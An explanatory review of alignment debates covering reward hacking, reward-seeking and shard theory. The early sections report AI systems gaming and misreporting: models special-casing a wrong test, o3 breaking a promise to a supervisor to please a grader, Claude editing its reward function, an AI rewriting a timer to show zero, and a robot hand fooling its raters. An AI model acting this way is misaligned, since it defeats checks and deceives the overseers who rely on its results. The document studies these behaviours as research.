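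Azarbal gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, simple programming problems and tests to check the solutions. One test in each problem was wrong. For example, one problem asked for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but the wrong test required it to return 20 for 10, 20 and 0. The only way to pass every test was to add a special case for the wrong one, which counted as a hack.

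The experiment then had four steps:

1. Azarbal told the model to pass the tests even if this required special exceptions. It produced hacks 28 percent of the time.
2. She generated ten answers to each problem and kept only honest solutions. Another AI judged the answers, and she removed two or three further hacks that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. She trained the model on these examples but deleted the instruction that had encouraged hacking.
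4. She tested it on new problems of the same kind.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When Azarbal kept the instruction in the training examples, the rate of hacking fell, as one would expect after training on honest solutions.

The reasoning that the model wrote before each answer probably explains this. It mentioned the tests in half of the 146 examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20 percent. In one example, the model considered working around the incorrect test, then decided to write the correct function first. Training on that example strengthens both the honest answer and the habit of considering workarounds nobody asked for.

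When Azarbal trained other models on the same data, GPT-4o hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But in every case, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. One commenter suggested that the method teaches a mostly honest model to think about cheating, whereas a model that already thinks about cheating mainly learns not to do it.

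The experiment covered only this kind of programming problem and a multiple-choice version of it. The model was trained to imitate selected answers, with the selection standing in for reward, so this wasn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. Several commenters wanted to see the results with the written reasoning removed, since the effect should largely disappear if the explanation is right. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. According to the report, this mechanism almost certainly isn't why leading models cheat today.

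Turner nevertheless called the result a win for the view that "reward reinforces previous computations", and gave himself and Quintin Pope "a bunch of points" for it. He said few people before them had suggested that what an AI learns depends on why it took an action, as well as which action it took.

Others disputed how much credit they deserved. Oliver Daniels pointed out that researchers had discussed AI systems getting high reward for the wrong reasons long before 2022. Another commenter replied that Azarbal's models had picked up a useless habit rather than pursued the wrong goal. A third thought the good parts of shard theory mostly explained to safety researchers how a standard training method works, though they had needed the explanation. A fourth thought many people could have predicted the result from the design, and that Turner deserved credit mainly for a way of thinking that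 had suggested an interesting experiment.

Turner's claim also has a technical problem. Training a model on its written reasoning makes it more likely to write similar reasoning. But as one commenter explained, training favours whatever change to the network most easily produces the same text, and that change need not strengthen the internal process that originally produced the text. The experiment supports the claim about written reasoning, but Turner's slogan is about internal computation. He had withdrawn almost the same slogan in November 2022, when he corrected the original post.

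### Do language models seek reward?

By 2025, language models were cheating on programming tests often enough that people asked Turner whether his post had been wrong. He replied in December that "reward hacking" covers both gaming the instructions, as when an AI writes the expected answers into a program without solving the problem, and seeking the reward itself, as when an AI changes its own reward function to give the highest possible number. He thought that nearly all the observed cases were gaming, and that his post had been about reward-seeking.

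He cited a study in which Anthropic gradually trained Claude on easier forms of cheating and then gave it a chance to edit its own reward function. Claude did so in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials.

This defence depends on a narrower definition than the original post gave. In 2022, Turner defined a reward optimizer as a system that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The system didn't need to represent reward internally. A model that reliably writes fake solutions to pass tests seems to fit this definition fairly well. In 2025, he made a public prediction with stricter conditions. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70 percent of the time in varied situations, after ordinary reinforcement learning, and also try to influence the reward signal itself.

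Even the stricter definition has unclear cases. A commenter mentioned an AI that was told to make a program run faster and instead rewrote the timer to always show zero. Someone replied that the timer supplies information to the reward function but isn't part of it, so rewriting it was still gaming the instructions. Turner's conditions also include deceiving whatever assigns the reward, and a fake solution that fools a test comes close.

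Commenters disagreed about whether it matters if an AI wants reward itself. One thought that an AI that wants reward and one that doesn't would behave almost identically, except in rare cases where they could overwrite their reward directly. Another thought the distinction should change researchers' priorities, because if an AI wants reward, developers know what it wants and their main job is to protect the reward function from tampering.

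Turner conceded a mistake. In 2022 he had assumed that a system wouldn't know about reward early in its training, so training couldn't strengthen thoughts about it. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. For this and other reasons, he now thought AI systems were more likely to want reward, though he still predicted that ordinary training wouldn't produce one that met his conditions.

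*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to ask when training would favour thoughts about reward. Suppose an AI thinks about how to please the grader in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task. Those attempts earn an average reward of *g*, and the others earn *h*. Its overall average is

*R* = *p* *g* + (1 − *p*) *h*,

which increases with *p* at the rate *g* − *h*. Training therefore encourages thoughts about the grader for as long as they help. But the AI also gets better at both approaches, and the one it uses more often gets more practice.

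If *p* starts at 1 in 1,000, ordinary attempts get 999 times as much practice. On a single kind of task, they may catch up before thoughts about the grader become common. The outcome can be different with many kinds of task, because asking "what will the grader check?" may help with programming, essays and mathematics. Learning to ask it in one of these makes it more common in the others, while a trick for handling dates in a program doesn't transfer in the same way.

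In simulations with up to 10,000 kinds of task, reward-seeking prevailed once the tasks were varied enough. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more variety it needed, roughly following a power law. This result gives a mathematical form to the exception Turner noted in 2022.

The model assumes that thinking about the grader is useful on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. A commenter objected that it might be an extra burden, since knowing what the grader wants doesn't help an AI that can't do the task. The author admitted that several assumptions were unrealistic and proposed experiments to check them. The model also counts an AI as reward-seeking even if it wants reward only as a means to something else, whereas Turner's prediction was about systems that value reward for its own sake.

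In December 2025, Turner said that researchers couldn't reliably tell why an AI acted as it did, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to test for one motive, reward-seeking. They trained some copies of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards one kind of behaviour, and other copies on documents describing a grader that rewards a conflicting kind. They then gave all the copies the same choice. If a model isn't seeking reward from the grader, its choice should be the same whichever documents it was trained on.

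In one test, a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. It broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, compared with 9 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. Its written reasoning often made the motive explicit.

This comes close to Turner's 2022 definition. When the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it gave up on the task about nine times out of ten. Valuing honesty can't alone explain this, because the model broke the promise nearly as often when it believed the opposite about the grader. The result doesn't meet Turner's 2025 conditions, because the model didn't try to tamper with the reward. It also leaves open whether the model valued reward for its own sake.

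Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. On average, the documents shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 33 percent. The figure was 86 percent for a copy that the researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. The model was therefore already responding to the grader before that training, which made the response much stronger. Turner had allowed for a weak, secondary interest in reward, but o3's swing from 9 to 87 percent is hard to call weak, at least in the situation it faced.

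## What did reviewers credit and fault in the shard theory of human values?

The main reviewer of "The shard theory of human values" thought most of its claims were at least approximately true, but that almost none of the true claims were original and the new ones were usually somewhat confused. The criticism about originality mostly holds up, although Pope and Turner had acknowledged some of what they borrowed. The criticism about confusion depends largely on a claim about what genes can do, which is easier to defend in a narrow form than in the form its title suggests.

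### How a juice pouch becomes a value

The post assumes three things about the brain. The local wiring of the cortex, where most complex thinking happens, starts out more or less random, although genes set its overall structure. The brain constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, and corrects itself when it is wrong. It also does reinforcement learning, using a crude reward system that genes build into its older parts.

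Pope and Turner use these assumptions to tell a story about a baby and a pouch of apple juice. Like the lollipop story, it begins with simple reflexes. As the baby's predictions improve, the baby starts to keep track of things it can't see. One day it turns around, finds the pouch it expected to be there and drinks. The sugar strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing, but only in situations where the baby believes there is juice behind it.

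The habit is now connected to a belief about the world, not just to the sight of juice. If Pope and Turner are right, the brain partly solves the pointers problem, because the value forms around a concept the child already has.

Once the child can plan, its shards "bid" for plans. The juice shard makes the child more likely to choose plans it expects to lead to juice. Pope and Turner guessed that most shards are no more agents than a thermostat or a bacterium is, and that shards share a single model of the world.

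The strength of a bid depends on the situation. One of the post's examples is a shopper who stays out of the sweets aisle to avoid temptation. The numbers here are invented:

| Where the shopper is | Bid for buying sweets | Bid against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket entrance | 2 | 5 | Plans a route around the aisle |
| Sweets aisle | 8 | 5 | Buys sweets |

At the entrance, the shopper can prevent the stronger bid from arising by taking a detour to avoid seeing the sweets. Someone with one fixed ranking of outcomes would have no reason to do this, because seeing the sweets wouldn't change what they wanted.

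### What could count against the theory?

Pope and Turner used the same idea to explain several familiar behaviours. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning nearby, but few give the same amount to save a child far away. They argued that people were mostly rewarded for helping children face to face, so the relevant shard is most active when they can see the child. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, people gave what they thought were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Pope and Turner attributed this to shards for obedience that developed around parents and teachers.

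These are explanations of things people already knew. To show that the theory also rules something out, Pope and Turner made up a claim that tall sunflowers make people timid and easier to sell things to. They said that no plausible history of rewards would produce a shard with that effect, and that the theory therefore correctly implies the claim is false. One commenter thought they could easily invent a suitable history, starting from sunflowers as a symbol of calm, unthreatening nature.

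Another commenter asked for predictions that could prove the theory wrong. The reply was that the best way to refute it would be to refute its assumptions, for example by showing that the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning. The theory rules out few values, because different histories of reward can produce very different ones, so "mostly true" is weaker praise than it sounds. Nobody has a record of every reward in a person's childhood, and without one it is hard to show that the theory is wrong.

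The post is open about some gaps. Many people prefer $500 today to $505 tomorrow, but prefer $505 in 366 days to $500 in 365. Suppose someone discounts money by a constant factor δ for each day of waiting. If they take the $500 today, then

500 > 505δ.

Multiplying both sides by δ³⁶⁵ gives

500δ³⁶⁵ > 505δ³⁶⁶,

so they should take the $500 next year too. Shards could explain the switch if immediate and distant payments activate different ones, but Pope and Turner admitted that they had no satisfying account of why this would happen. They also mentioned an experiment on pigeons that seemed to contradict their explanation of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because of what you have already put into it.

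*Shard theory is it true for humans* (2024) compared the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate a situation with what follows. But the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make learning about values less local than it suggests. If a general belief can lead someone to apply a value learned in one setting to another, their values should vary less with the situation. Pope and Turner had left part of this subject for later, including how people acquire values through moral reflection, imitation and culture.

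### Was any of it new?

The main reviewer credited shard theory with social success. Enough people voted for the posts, wrote about them and discussed them in person that the ideas became visible to alignment researchers generally. Terms such as "shard" caught on, and some people at the leading AI companies started thinking about the mathematical structure of human values. The reviewer thought that anyone who wanted to follow these conversations probably needed to read at least the basics.

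But the reviewer thought most of the true claims were already available in predictive processing, active inference and models of the mind as a group of agents. Predictive processing is the view that the brain constantly predicts its own input and learns from its errors, which is almost exactly the post's second assumption. Active inference extends this to action. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Kulveit describes active inference as an ambitious field that came out of neuroscience. Its supporters, including the neuroscientist Karl Friston, claim to have a very general theory of agency in living things.

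A commenter on one of Turner's posts, whom another user addressed as Jan, used hunger to explain active inference. On this account, genes fix a prediction in the brain, "I am not hungry", and when it is false, the person can make it true by eating. The brain then develops machinery around this prediction that finds food, recognises it and plans how to get it. This machinery behaves rather like a small agent that cares only about food. The commenter said they had been trying to point people to this idea for years, under the name "agenty subparts". These subparts have a lot in common with shards.

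The idea of bidding has precedents too. One commenter quoted a passage about lampreys from *The Hungry Brain*, a book on the neuroscience of eating. Different regions of a lamprey's brain bid for actions such as mating or fleeing, and a structure called the striatum gives the strongest bidder control of the muscles. The commenter thought this made shard theory more likely to be true, because Pope and Turner seemed to have worked out the idea independently. The commenter and the reviewer could both be right, since independent rediscovery is evidence that an idea is correct and also that it isn't new.

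In the post, Pope and Turner call all three of the theory's assumptions fairly mainstream. They refer readers to Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, for the first, and to the book *On Intelligence* for the second. CHAI introduced the theory as starting from predictive processing and reinforcement learning. Pope also mentioned predictive processing in a 2023 interview on AXRP, when he compared the brain's learning with the training of language models.

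Pope and Turner mainly added an account of how crude rewards become attached to learned concepts, and the suggestion that AI training might work the same way. This part of the theory does differ from active inference, in which a fixed prediction such as "I am not hungry" keeps supplying the goal for as long as the person lives. In shard theory, reward shapes a value that can later work against the reward system, as when someone refuses heroin. The reviewer listed "naive RL intuitions" among the confused new claims, and may have had this part of the theory in mind.

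The reviewer also complained that new names for existing ideas make it harder for alignment researchers to find the existing work and for people who know that work to contribute. The reviewer suspected that LessWrong encourages this, because an author gets more credit for reinventing an idea under a new name than for pointing to someone else's paper.

The post partly supports this complaint. It defines a value as any influence on decisions that depends on context, so a weakness for donuts counts as one. A commenter pointed out that philosophers would call this a desire, since people can believe something is good without wanting to pursue it. Another noticed that reinforcement learning researchers had written about a similar idea since 1999, calling it "options", which are small policies that a higher-level controller switches on and off. The word "shard" came from the phrase "shard of desire"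 in an essay by Yudkowsky, a reference that would help a regular reader of the forum but not a neuroscientist.

### Can genes point to a learned concept?

The reviewer's other example of a confused new claim comes from Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Turner compares genes to engineers who want an AI to value trees but have to write all their code before training begins. The AI will probably learn a concept of a tree, but the engineers can't know where in the network it will be or what form it will take. Turner argues that genes likewise can't specify a circuit that fires whenever a person thinks about death, because the genome has no information about where the brain will store that concept.

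But genes can attach circuits to the eyes, nose and tongue, which are always in the same place. For example, they could build a crude detector for cute faces and connect it to the reward system. Turner concluded that people must learn most of their more abstract concerns, such as caring about status or wanting to punish cheats, from simple signals like this one.

He set out three possibilities:

1. The problem is solvable, and genes have solved it.
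2. Genes have solved it in a way that AI developers can't copy.
3. Genes can't directly identify most of the concepts that people care about.

Turner argued for the third, and thought it would be very good news. Most people care about others, so if genes can't find the concept of another person, there must be a way to instil that concern without finding the concept. Developers might be able to use similar methods on an AI whose concepts they can't read.

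A possible objection is that concepts might always form in the same positions relative to one another, which would let genes locate them. Turner replied that people blind from birth develop a very different brain layout and still care about other people. One critic didn't think this was decisive, because nobody understands how the physical layout relates to the computation, so the relationships that genes might rely on could be the same in blind and sighted people.

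A reviewer called the post influential but thought it had confused many readers by ignoring the order in which brains evolved. Animals had circuits for hunger, fear and mating long before they had a cortex. Evolution connected the newer parts of the brain to these circuits through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. The cortex learns, among other things, to predict these internal signals, so its concepts are tied to the old circuits from the start. In the reviewer's example, just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon activates the body's old fear chemistry, and people plan to avoid such situations. On this account, the genome doesn't have to locate the concept of an armed stranger in the brain.

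Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older circuits. But he asked what evidence there was that they give genes meaningful access to abstract concepts, since his post was about that question. The example of the armed stranger doesn't answer that question, because the thought would make your heart race whether the connection was innate or learned from films and frightening experiences.

A commenter on "The shard theory of human values" raised two cases that are better evidence. Rats that are short of salt are drawn to signals that very salty water is coming. Female mammals whose brains have been changed by pregnancy hormones start grooming their young as soon as they give birth, although they have never done it before. Someone replied that the simplest version of shard theory "loses points" on both. Under the theory, you would expect the animal to need some rewarding experience first,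 but a change in the body seems to be enough to change what it wants. That is closer to the reviewer's account, but it doesn't show that genes can locate something as abstract as death or fairness.

Another commenter argued that genes solve the problem with temporary stand-ins. A newly hatched chick has a crude built-in detector for large moving things nearby, which are almost always its parents. The detector needs to work only until the chick has learned what its parents look like. If a person or a glider comes along at the wrong moment, the chick follows that instead. But Turner had allowed for this kind of detector from the beginning, because genes can hardwire the detection of visible movement.

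So the disagreement is partly about the word "directly". The commenter called Jan admitted that it wasn't clear whether interoception should count as a direct or an indirect route. Another commenter suggested replacing the word with something measurable. Let *g* be a person's genes, *e* their environment and *h* some value they end up with. You could then compare

I(*g*; *h*) and I(*e*; *h*),

the information that genes and environment each carry about the value. This would be a good way to find out how much genes matter, which is also what the objection from heritability is about. But Pope was more interested in the mechanism, since developers would need to know how genes influence values before they could copy the method.

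Turner considered a more cautious title, saying that values "seem" inaccessible, but decided against it. In the comments he defended the narrower claim that genes can't build a detector for a learned concept, and accepted that they have plenty of indirect influence. People who remembered only the title could easily have thought he denied this influence too.

He also revised his estimate several times. At first he gave less than a 4 percent chance that evolution had found a way to detect when someone is thinking about other people. After talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that genes can access several interesting mental events at about 8 percent, then lowered it to 3 percent in August 2022. In October 2024 he raised it to 30 percent because of gradient routing, a way of training neural networks that confines what they learn from certain data to a chosen part of the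 network. Turner didn't know whether genes can do something similar in the cortex, but if they can, they might be able to locate a concept roughly. This change came after the 2022 Review had ended and moved him somewhat closer to the reviewer's position, though for a different reason.

### People as evidence about AI

"Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment" starts from the observation that people are the only general intelligences known to acquire human-compatible values. Pope strengthened the argument on AXRP by comparing two ways of copying a painting. A photograph matches the colours almost perfectly, while a person with a brush matches them less well but produces a copy that also has brushstrokes and smells of paint. Pope thinks nobody knows the full list of things that matter about human values. If so, it is safer to copy the process that produced those values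 than to list the features we know about and train an AI to match them.

He was also encouraged by how much people differ. The most altruistic of 1,024 random people will be far more altruistic than the average person, and picking out that person takes only log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information. So a fairly small adjustment to someone's genes and upbringing might have a large effect on how much they care about others. A commenter replied that this works only because humans already care about one another to some extent. If you chose 1,024 agents at random from all possible ones, probably none would be any use.

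Commenters disagreed about whether developers could copy the process. One thought people learn to cooperate because they live among others of roughly equal power who respond to what they do, which wouldn't be true of a very powerful AI. The reply was that developers control an AI's rewards completely, so they could reward cooperation even without equals. But another commenter pointed out that high-functioning sociopaths grow up in the same society as everyone else. This suggests that the innate reward system matters a great deal, and nobody knows exactly what it rewards. That is a serious problem for Pope's plan, because developers would be missing one of the main parts of the process they need to copy.

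### Soares's diamonds

Nate Soares, who also criticised Wentworth's theorems, wrote "Contra shard theory" as a critique of Turner's "A shot at the diamond-alignment problem", which described how someone might train an AI that really wants to make diamonds.

Soares thought the plan would fail in one of two ways. Training that is all about diamonds would produce a robot that heads for diamonds but never learns to think. Training varied enough to teach it to think would also reward many other things, so the AI would pick up goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. He also expected any goal related to diamonds to come out slightly wrong. For example, the AI might want to be near diamonds, or might like anything that glitters.

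One answer is in the title of a later post in *Shard Theory*, "Alignment allows 'nonrobust' decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading". People have many imprecise and conflicting motives, but many people still treat others well. Similarly, an AI might have some odd interest in glitter and still make diamonds.

This is a reasonable answer for an AI that stays about as muddled as a person, but it is less convincing if the AI can think about its own values and reorganise them. In another discussion, someone asked whether a mind made of shards would eventually settle on a single utility function and maximise it. The reply was that many such minds probably would, but that they would make the function as a tool for their own purposes. Its contents would still depend on which shards had the most influence when the agent made it. If the diamond shard was one of dozens, the function might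 give diamonds little weight.

This also weakens a claim by one of the theory's most enthusiastic readers, who called "The shard theory of human values" one of the most important posts ever on LessWrong. The reader thought it cast serious doubt on arguments for AI risk that expect a capable AI to pursue one simple goal in every situation, but a system that starts out as a collection of shards might still end up pursuing one such goal.

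### Looking for shards in a network

In 2023, Turner and several colleagues looked for something like shards in a small neural network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They could make the network largely ignore the cheese by subtracting a fixed set of numbers from its internal activity. "Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector" applied a similar technique to a language model.

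The maze network fits shard theory fairly well, since it seems to have more than one goal and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues. But the idea that training can leave a network with several goals doesn't depend on Pope and Turner's account of the human brain. The work on GPT-2-XL provides weaker support, because you can change what a model writes about without assuming that it values anything. Someone could also accept the result of the 2025 experiment on cheating, for which Turner claimed credit, without believing in shards.

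## How did the reviews differ from the first reception?

Reviewers repeated some of the objections readers had raised when the posts were new, but left out several others that were at least as good. Early readers had also asked questions, suggested experiments and sometimes offered to help, while reviewers mostly assessed what the ideas had led to.

| Post | Raised early and again in reviews | Raised early, mostly absent from reviews | New in the reviews |
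|---|---|---|---|
| "Alignment By Default" | Human values are not well defined | Values have to change as the world does | An AI's own hypotheses could be hostile |
| "Project Intro" | It is unclear what would test the hypothesis | Concepts depend on culture and task | The post is hard for beginners |
| "The shard theory of human values" | The theory resembles older ones | It shares the flaws of training on human feedback | Its vocabulary cuts it off from existing research |

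### "Alignment By Default": the same doubt, a year earlier

The Alignment Newsletter summarised new research and gave a short opinion on each item. Its draft entry on "Alignment By Default", posted as a comment, broadly agreed with Wentworth about what networks learn. A neural network can memorise random noise, but in practice it often learns real structure. So a network trained on plenty of data about people should learn a lot about what they care about.

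The newsletter's writer was less hopeful about using those values as an AI's goal. Our values don't tell us what to do in every situation, as disagreements among moral philosophers show. An AI that adopted today's values would probably become less aligned as the world changed. People in 1850 had views about privacy, for example, but those views hardly settle what a company may do with your phone's location. An AI could also learn the process by which people form their values, but the writer thought this was a much less natural concept.

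The writer preferred to train an AI to "be helpful to the user" or to do what people would want on reflection. More than a year later, one of the post's reviewers reached nearly the same conclusion, expressing similar doubts about "human values" and preferring concepts such as following human norms.

The reviewers took the technical arguments further than the first readers had, especially about hypotheses that predict well until they have a chance to do harm. But they largely dropped the point about a changing world, which would still be a problem even if an AI learned exactly the right concept of today's values.

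### "Project Intro": do different people have different concepts?

A LessWrong moderator picked "Project Intro" for promotion and called the research "pretty compelling". One of the main critics in the comments was also optimistic about the project, but thought the strong form of the natural abstraction hypothesis was "pretty much false", because people have almost identical brains and yet different languages, cultures and academic fields divide up the world differently. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and a very capable AI might similarly have an equally useful concept that people haven't thought of yet.

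The critic distinguished the weaker claim that useful summaries of the world exist from the stronger claim that any given thing has a single natural summary, which both we and our AI systems would end up using. The stronger claim would make alignment much easier, but competing schools within a science seem to be evidence against it. The critic still hoped that an AI could learn enough useful concepts to include ours, and that researchers could then pick ours out.

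Another commenter argued that concepts depend on what people are trying to do, and gave two examples. On a voyage, traditional Polynesian navigators picture a third island off to one side and track its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, though it is sometimes entirely imaginary. The navigators had great difficulty understanding maps drawn from above, even though both groups were thinking about the same sea. The second example was American property law, which once gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height, but changed once there were aeroplanes.

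Wentworth replied that a mind's needs affect which natural abstractions it uses, but not which ones exist. People on a tropical island may never need the concept of snow. But if they do acquire it, it will be the same concept that other people have, because there is no endless range of slightly different concepts they could acquire instead. He thought this explained how one person can learn what another means by a word from only a few examples. He also thought that property was a natural concept the law had defined poorly, and that lawyers had to repair the definition when aeroplanes appeared.

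Someone else doubted that concepts are so cleanly separated. They compared a mind's concepts to the palette of 100 colours that best reproduces a picture of a dog, and asked why concepts shouldn't shift gradually with small changes in the mind or its training. Wentworth answered with a picture of points in six clumps, arranged in two rows of three. One program might group the points into the six clumps, another into the two rows and another into the three columns. The boundaries they draw will differ slightly, but you wouldn't expect to find programs at every stage between six groups and one.

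This answers the worry about small differences well, but the navigators are a harder case. One mind might group by rows and another by columns, and both groupings would be natural. Engineers would still have to translate between them, and the hypothesis was supposed to make that work easier.

The post's only reviewer didn't discuss any of this, but the two critiques of March 2023 raised similar objections. Jenner and colleagues noted that no theorem showed abstractions to be distinct, and Soares expected there to be a great many of them. Another early commenter found it plausible that "tree" is a natural concept but doubted that "justice" is, because human ideas of justice probably depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. Wentworth later conceded much the same point in his reply to the reviews of "Alignment By Default", where he distinguished human values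 from the things they are about.

### Experiments in the comments

A commenter also anticipated the reviewer's question about what would count as success, asking whether researchers could test convergence by checking if different systems make the same predictions. Wentworth ruled out this test, which would have been the easiest, because the hypothesis is about the structures that systems use internally, and two systems can make identical predictions using very different ones.

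The newsletter's entry on "Project Intro" described a first result from one of Wentworth's follow-up posts. He generated a large random network of variables with linear relationships and compared two distant regions of 110 variables each. The information they shared had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how you count. This supports the claim that short summaries are enough, at least for that kind of system. It provides little evidence about whether people use such summaries, since nobody has everyday words for parts of a random network.

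Wentworth also suggested an experiment to a reader who had offered to help. It was to simulate some realistic objects in fine detail and measure how small changes at the start affect the state at the end. If *x*₀ is the list of all the starting positions and velocities and *x*ₜ is the same list at a later time, a small change δ at the start changes the end by about

*J*δ, where *J* = ∂*x*ₜ/∂*x*₀.

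If only a few kinds of change at the start make much difference later, a short summary is enough. Wentworth expected each of these to correspond roughly to an object people would recognise. For example, a wheel made of 100 particles on a flat surface takes 400 numbers to describe, covering every particle's position and velocity. If its internal vibrations die away, six numbers are enough to give the wheel's position, the direction it is turned, and how fast each is changing.

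The reader built a simple simulation that handled hundreds of particles for more than 1,000 steps, but the entries in *J* exploded even in an arrangement that looked stable. The reader suspected a mistake in the program or some kind of chaos among the individual particles that didn't show at larger scales. Chaos was also the obstacle Wentworth reported in "Project Update". This small, unsuccessful test was already under the post when the reviewer asked how the testing would work.

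Other readers worried that the project could do harm if it succeeded. One warned that an "abstraction thermometer" could speed up the development of AI, and Wentworth agreed there was some risk. With such a tool, engineers might be able to specify "a strawberry on a plate" precisely enough that an AI would produce one, but the AI would still be willing to take over the world to do it. If poor alignment was keeping companies from getting useful work out of their systems, the tool could remove that obstacle without making the systems safe. The reviewers of his three 2021 posts don't seem to have pursued this concern.

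### Shard theory: early enthusiasm and a worry about feedback

The moderator who promoted "The shard theory of human values" called it "big if true". The moderator liked its depth and detail but feared that its cool name would make it too popular. The main reviewer later made a similar point about its catchy terms.

Early readers noticed that shard theory resembled many older ideas, and usually took this as a good sign. One reader made the comparison with lampreys. Another thought of global workspace theory, in which many mental processes compete to broadcast their contents to the rest of the mind. A third cited the economist Douglas Bernheim's view that people work out how well off they are only when they need to. If someone asks how your life is going, you have to weigh your job against your bad back on the spot, and the weights may depend on what you were just doing. The reply was that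 shard theory could explain where preferences like this come from.

The reviewer drew the opposite conclusion from such similarities, that little in the theory was new. A reader who knew reinforcement learning had already come close to this complaint by comparing the theory to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One part of AlphaGo proposes moves, and another, the value network, estimates how good a position is. The reader suggested that shard theory just replaces the value network with a collection of shards. But a value network already learns to respond differently in different situations, so it isn't obvious what the word "shard" adds. It might be a readable description of what such networks do, or a claim that only some networks work this way.

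Others asked for more precision. The reader who had mentioned lampreys wanted a mathematical version of the theory that could be used to answer questions such as how many neurons make up a shard and whether neurons move between shards during training. The main reviewer didn't repeat these requests or the calls for predictions, though both would still have been fair a year later.

The longest early argument was about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate an AI's behaviour and the ratings serve as reward. A commenter thought shard theory resembled RLHF and would share its flaws. In one known case, a simulated robot hand learned to appear to pick up an object by placing itself in front of the camera. If people reward an AI because they wrongly believe it saved someone's life, the reward will strengthen whatever led to that mistake.

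The reply was that reward strengthens the routines that produced the behaviour, and these need not include an intention to deceive. People also seem to get their values from something like RLHF. If shard theory is right, anyone who argues that this kind of training can't produce good values has to explain why it worked on people. The commenter said it worked because people can't reliably deceive one another, which may not be true of a very capable AI. They added that nobody had yet made RLHF work on problems too big for people to judge properly.

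This was probably the best early objection, and the reviewer's phrase "naive RL intuitions" is at most a vague reference to it. The objection looks stronger now that language models have learned to cheat on tests. The argument that human values turned out acceptably isn't very reassuring if AI systems can fool their graders more often than children fool their parents.

Soares doubted that Turner's diamond plan would work. He also objected, under his forum name So8res, that even a partial success wouldn't teach researchers what they need to know to aim an idealised mind with unlimited computing power. Turner was looking for a method that might work on real networks, so the two were partly judging the plan by different standards.

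### The objection from heritability

Pope and Turner had argued that genes can't directly write abstract values into the brain. One early reader basically agreed, but didn't see how to reconcile this with genetics. Researchers have found, through twin studies and direct analysis of DNA, that political attitudes and many biases are heritable, and they can point to particular places in the genome that play a part.

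Turner replied that mathematical ability is heritable too, but probably not hardcoded, since our ancestors had little need for it. Genes might instead improve the learning settings of certain brain regions, or adjust how neurons connect before learning begins. He expected similar explanations for biases, and agreed that the genome helps shape them.

In October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller expanded this objection into a long critique. He called shard theory a "relatively Blank Slate" theory, meaning it leaves nearly everything to learning. His main evidence was a 2015 analysis of 2,748 papers on more than 14 million pairs of twins. On average, genetic differences accounted for 49 percent of the variation in the traits studied, and growing up in the same family usually accounted for very little. Miller put the genetic share for political values at about 40 percent, and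 cited evidence that religious belief, moral intuitions, tastes in food and many other traits are heritable.

The simplest method for estimating heritability compares two kinds of twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If *r*ᵢ and *r*𝒻 are the correlations between identical and fraternal twins on some trait, its heritability is roughly

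*h*² = 2(*r*ᵢ − *r*𝒻).

Suppose the correlation for liking apple juice is 0.5 in identical twins and 0.25 in fraternal twins. The heritability is then 0.5, and genes explain both correlations without any effect from a shared upbringing.

But this doesn't show how the genes have their effect. They might build a circuit that recognises juice, or they might make sugar taste better to some babies, who then develop stronger juice shards. Both mechanisms could produce the same two correlations, and shard theory would predict the second.

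Pope made a similar point in his reply to Miller. He was surprised that anyone saw shard theory as a blank slate theory, since he guessed that genes explain roughly half the variation in a typical trait, including values. The theory was about *how* genes influence values, and he didn't think it predicted any particular level of heritability, though it probably ruled out extreme genetic determinism.

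Miller had two further arguments. He pointed out that the genome never scans a finished heart or spine to build one, so it shouldn't need to scan the brain for the concept of death either. Evolution keeps the genes that happen to work. This is true, but Pope and Turner meant a different difficulty. A heart doesn't have to connect to something that each person learns separately and stores in a different place.

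Miller also argued that if genes only set up a simple reward system before birth, their influence should fade as people gain experience. Instead, the heritability of behaviour tends to rise with age. Steve Byrnes, whose work Pope and Turner had drawn on, found the rise unsurprising, arguing that experience gives genetic differences more chances to affect behaviour. He imagined Alice, whose innate reward system makes authoritarian ideas appealing to her. She never hears any as a sheltered child, but as an adult she meets more people and reads more widely, so she is more likely to come across such ideas and like them.

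Shard theory still has to explain the results of twin studies. Pope and Turner's examples emphasize what parents and teachers reward, but differences between families seem to matter surprisingly little for many adult values. This doesn't refute the theory, since two children in the same home can have very different experiences. But it suggests that the innate reward system has a large influence on adult values, and developers who want to copy how people form values would need to know much more about that system.

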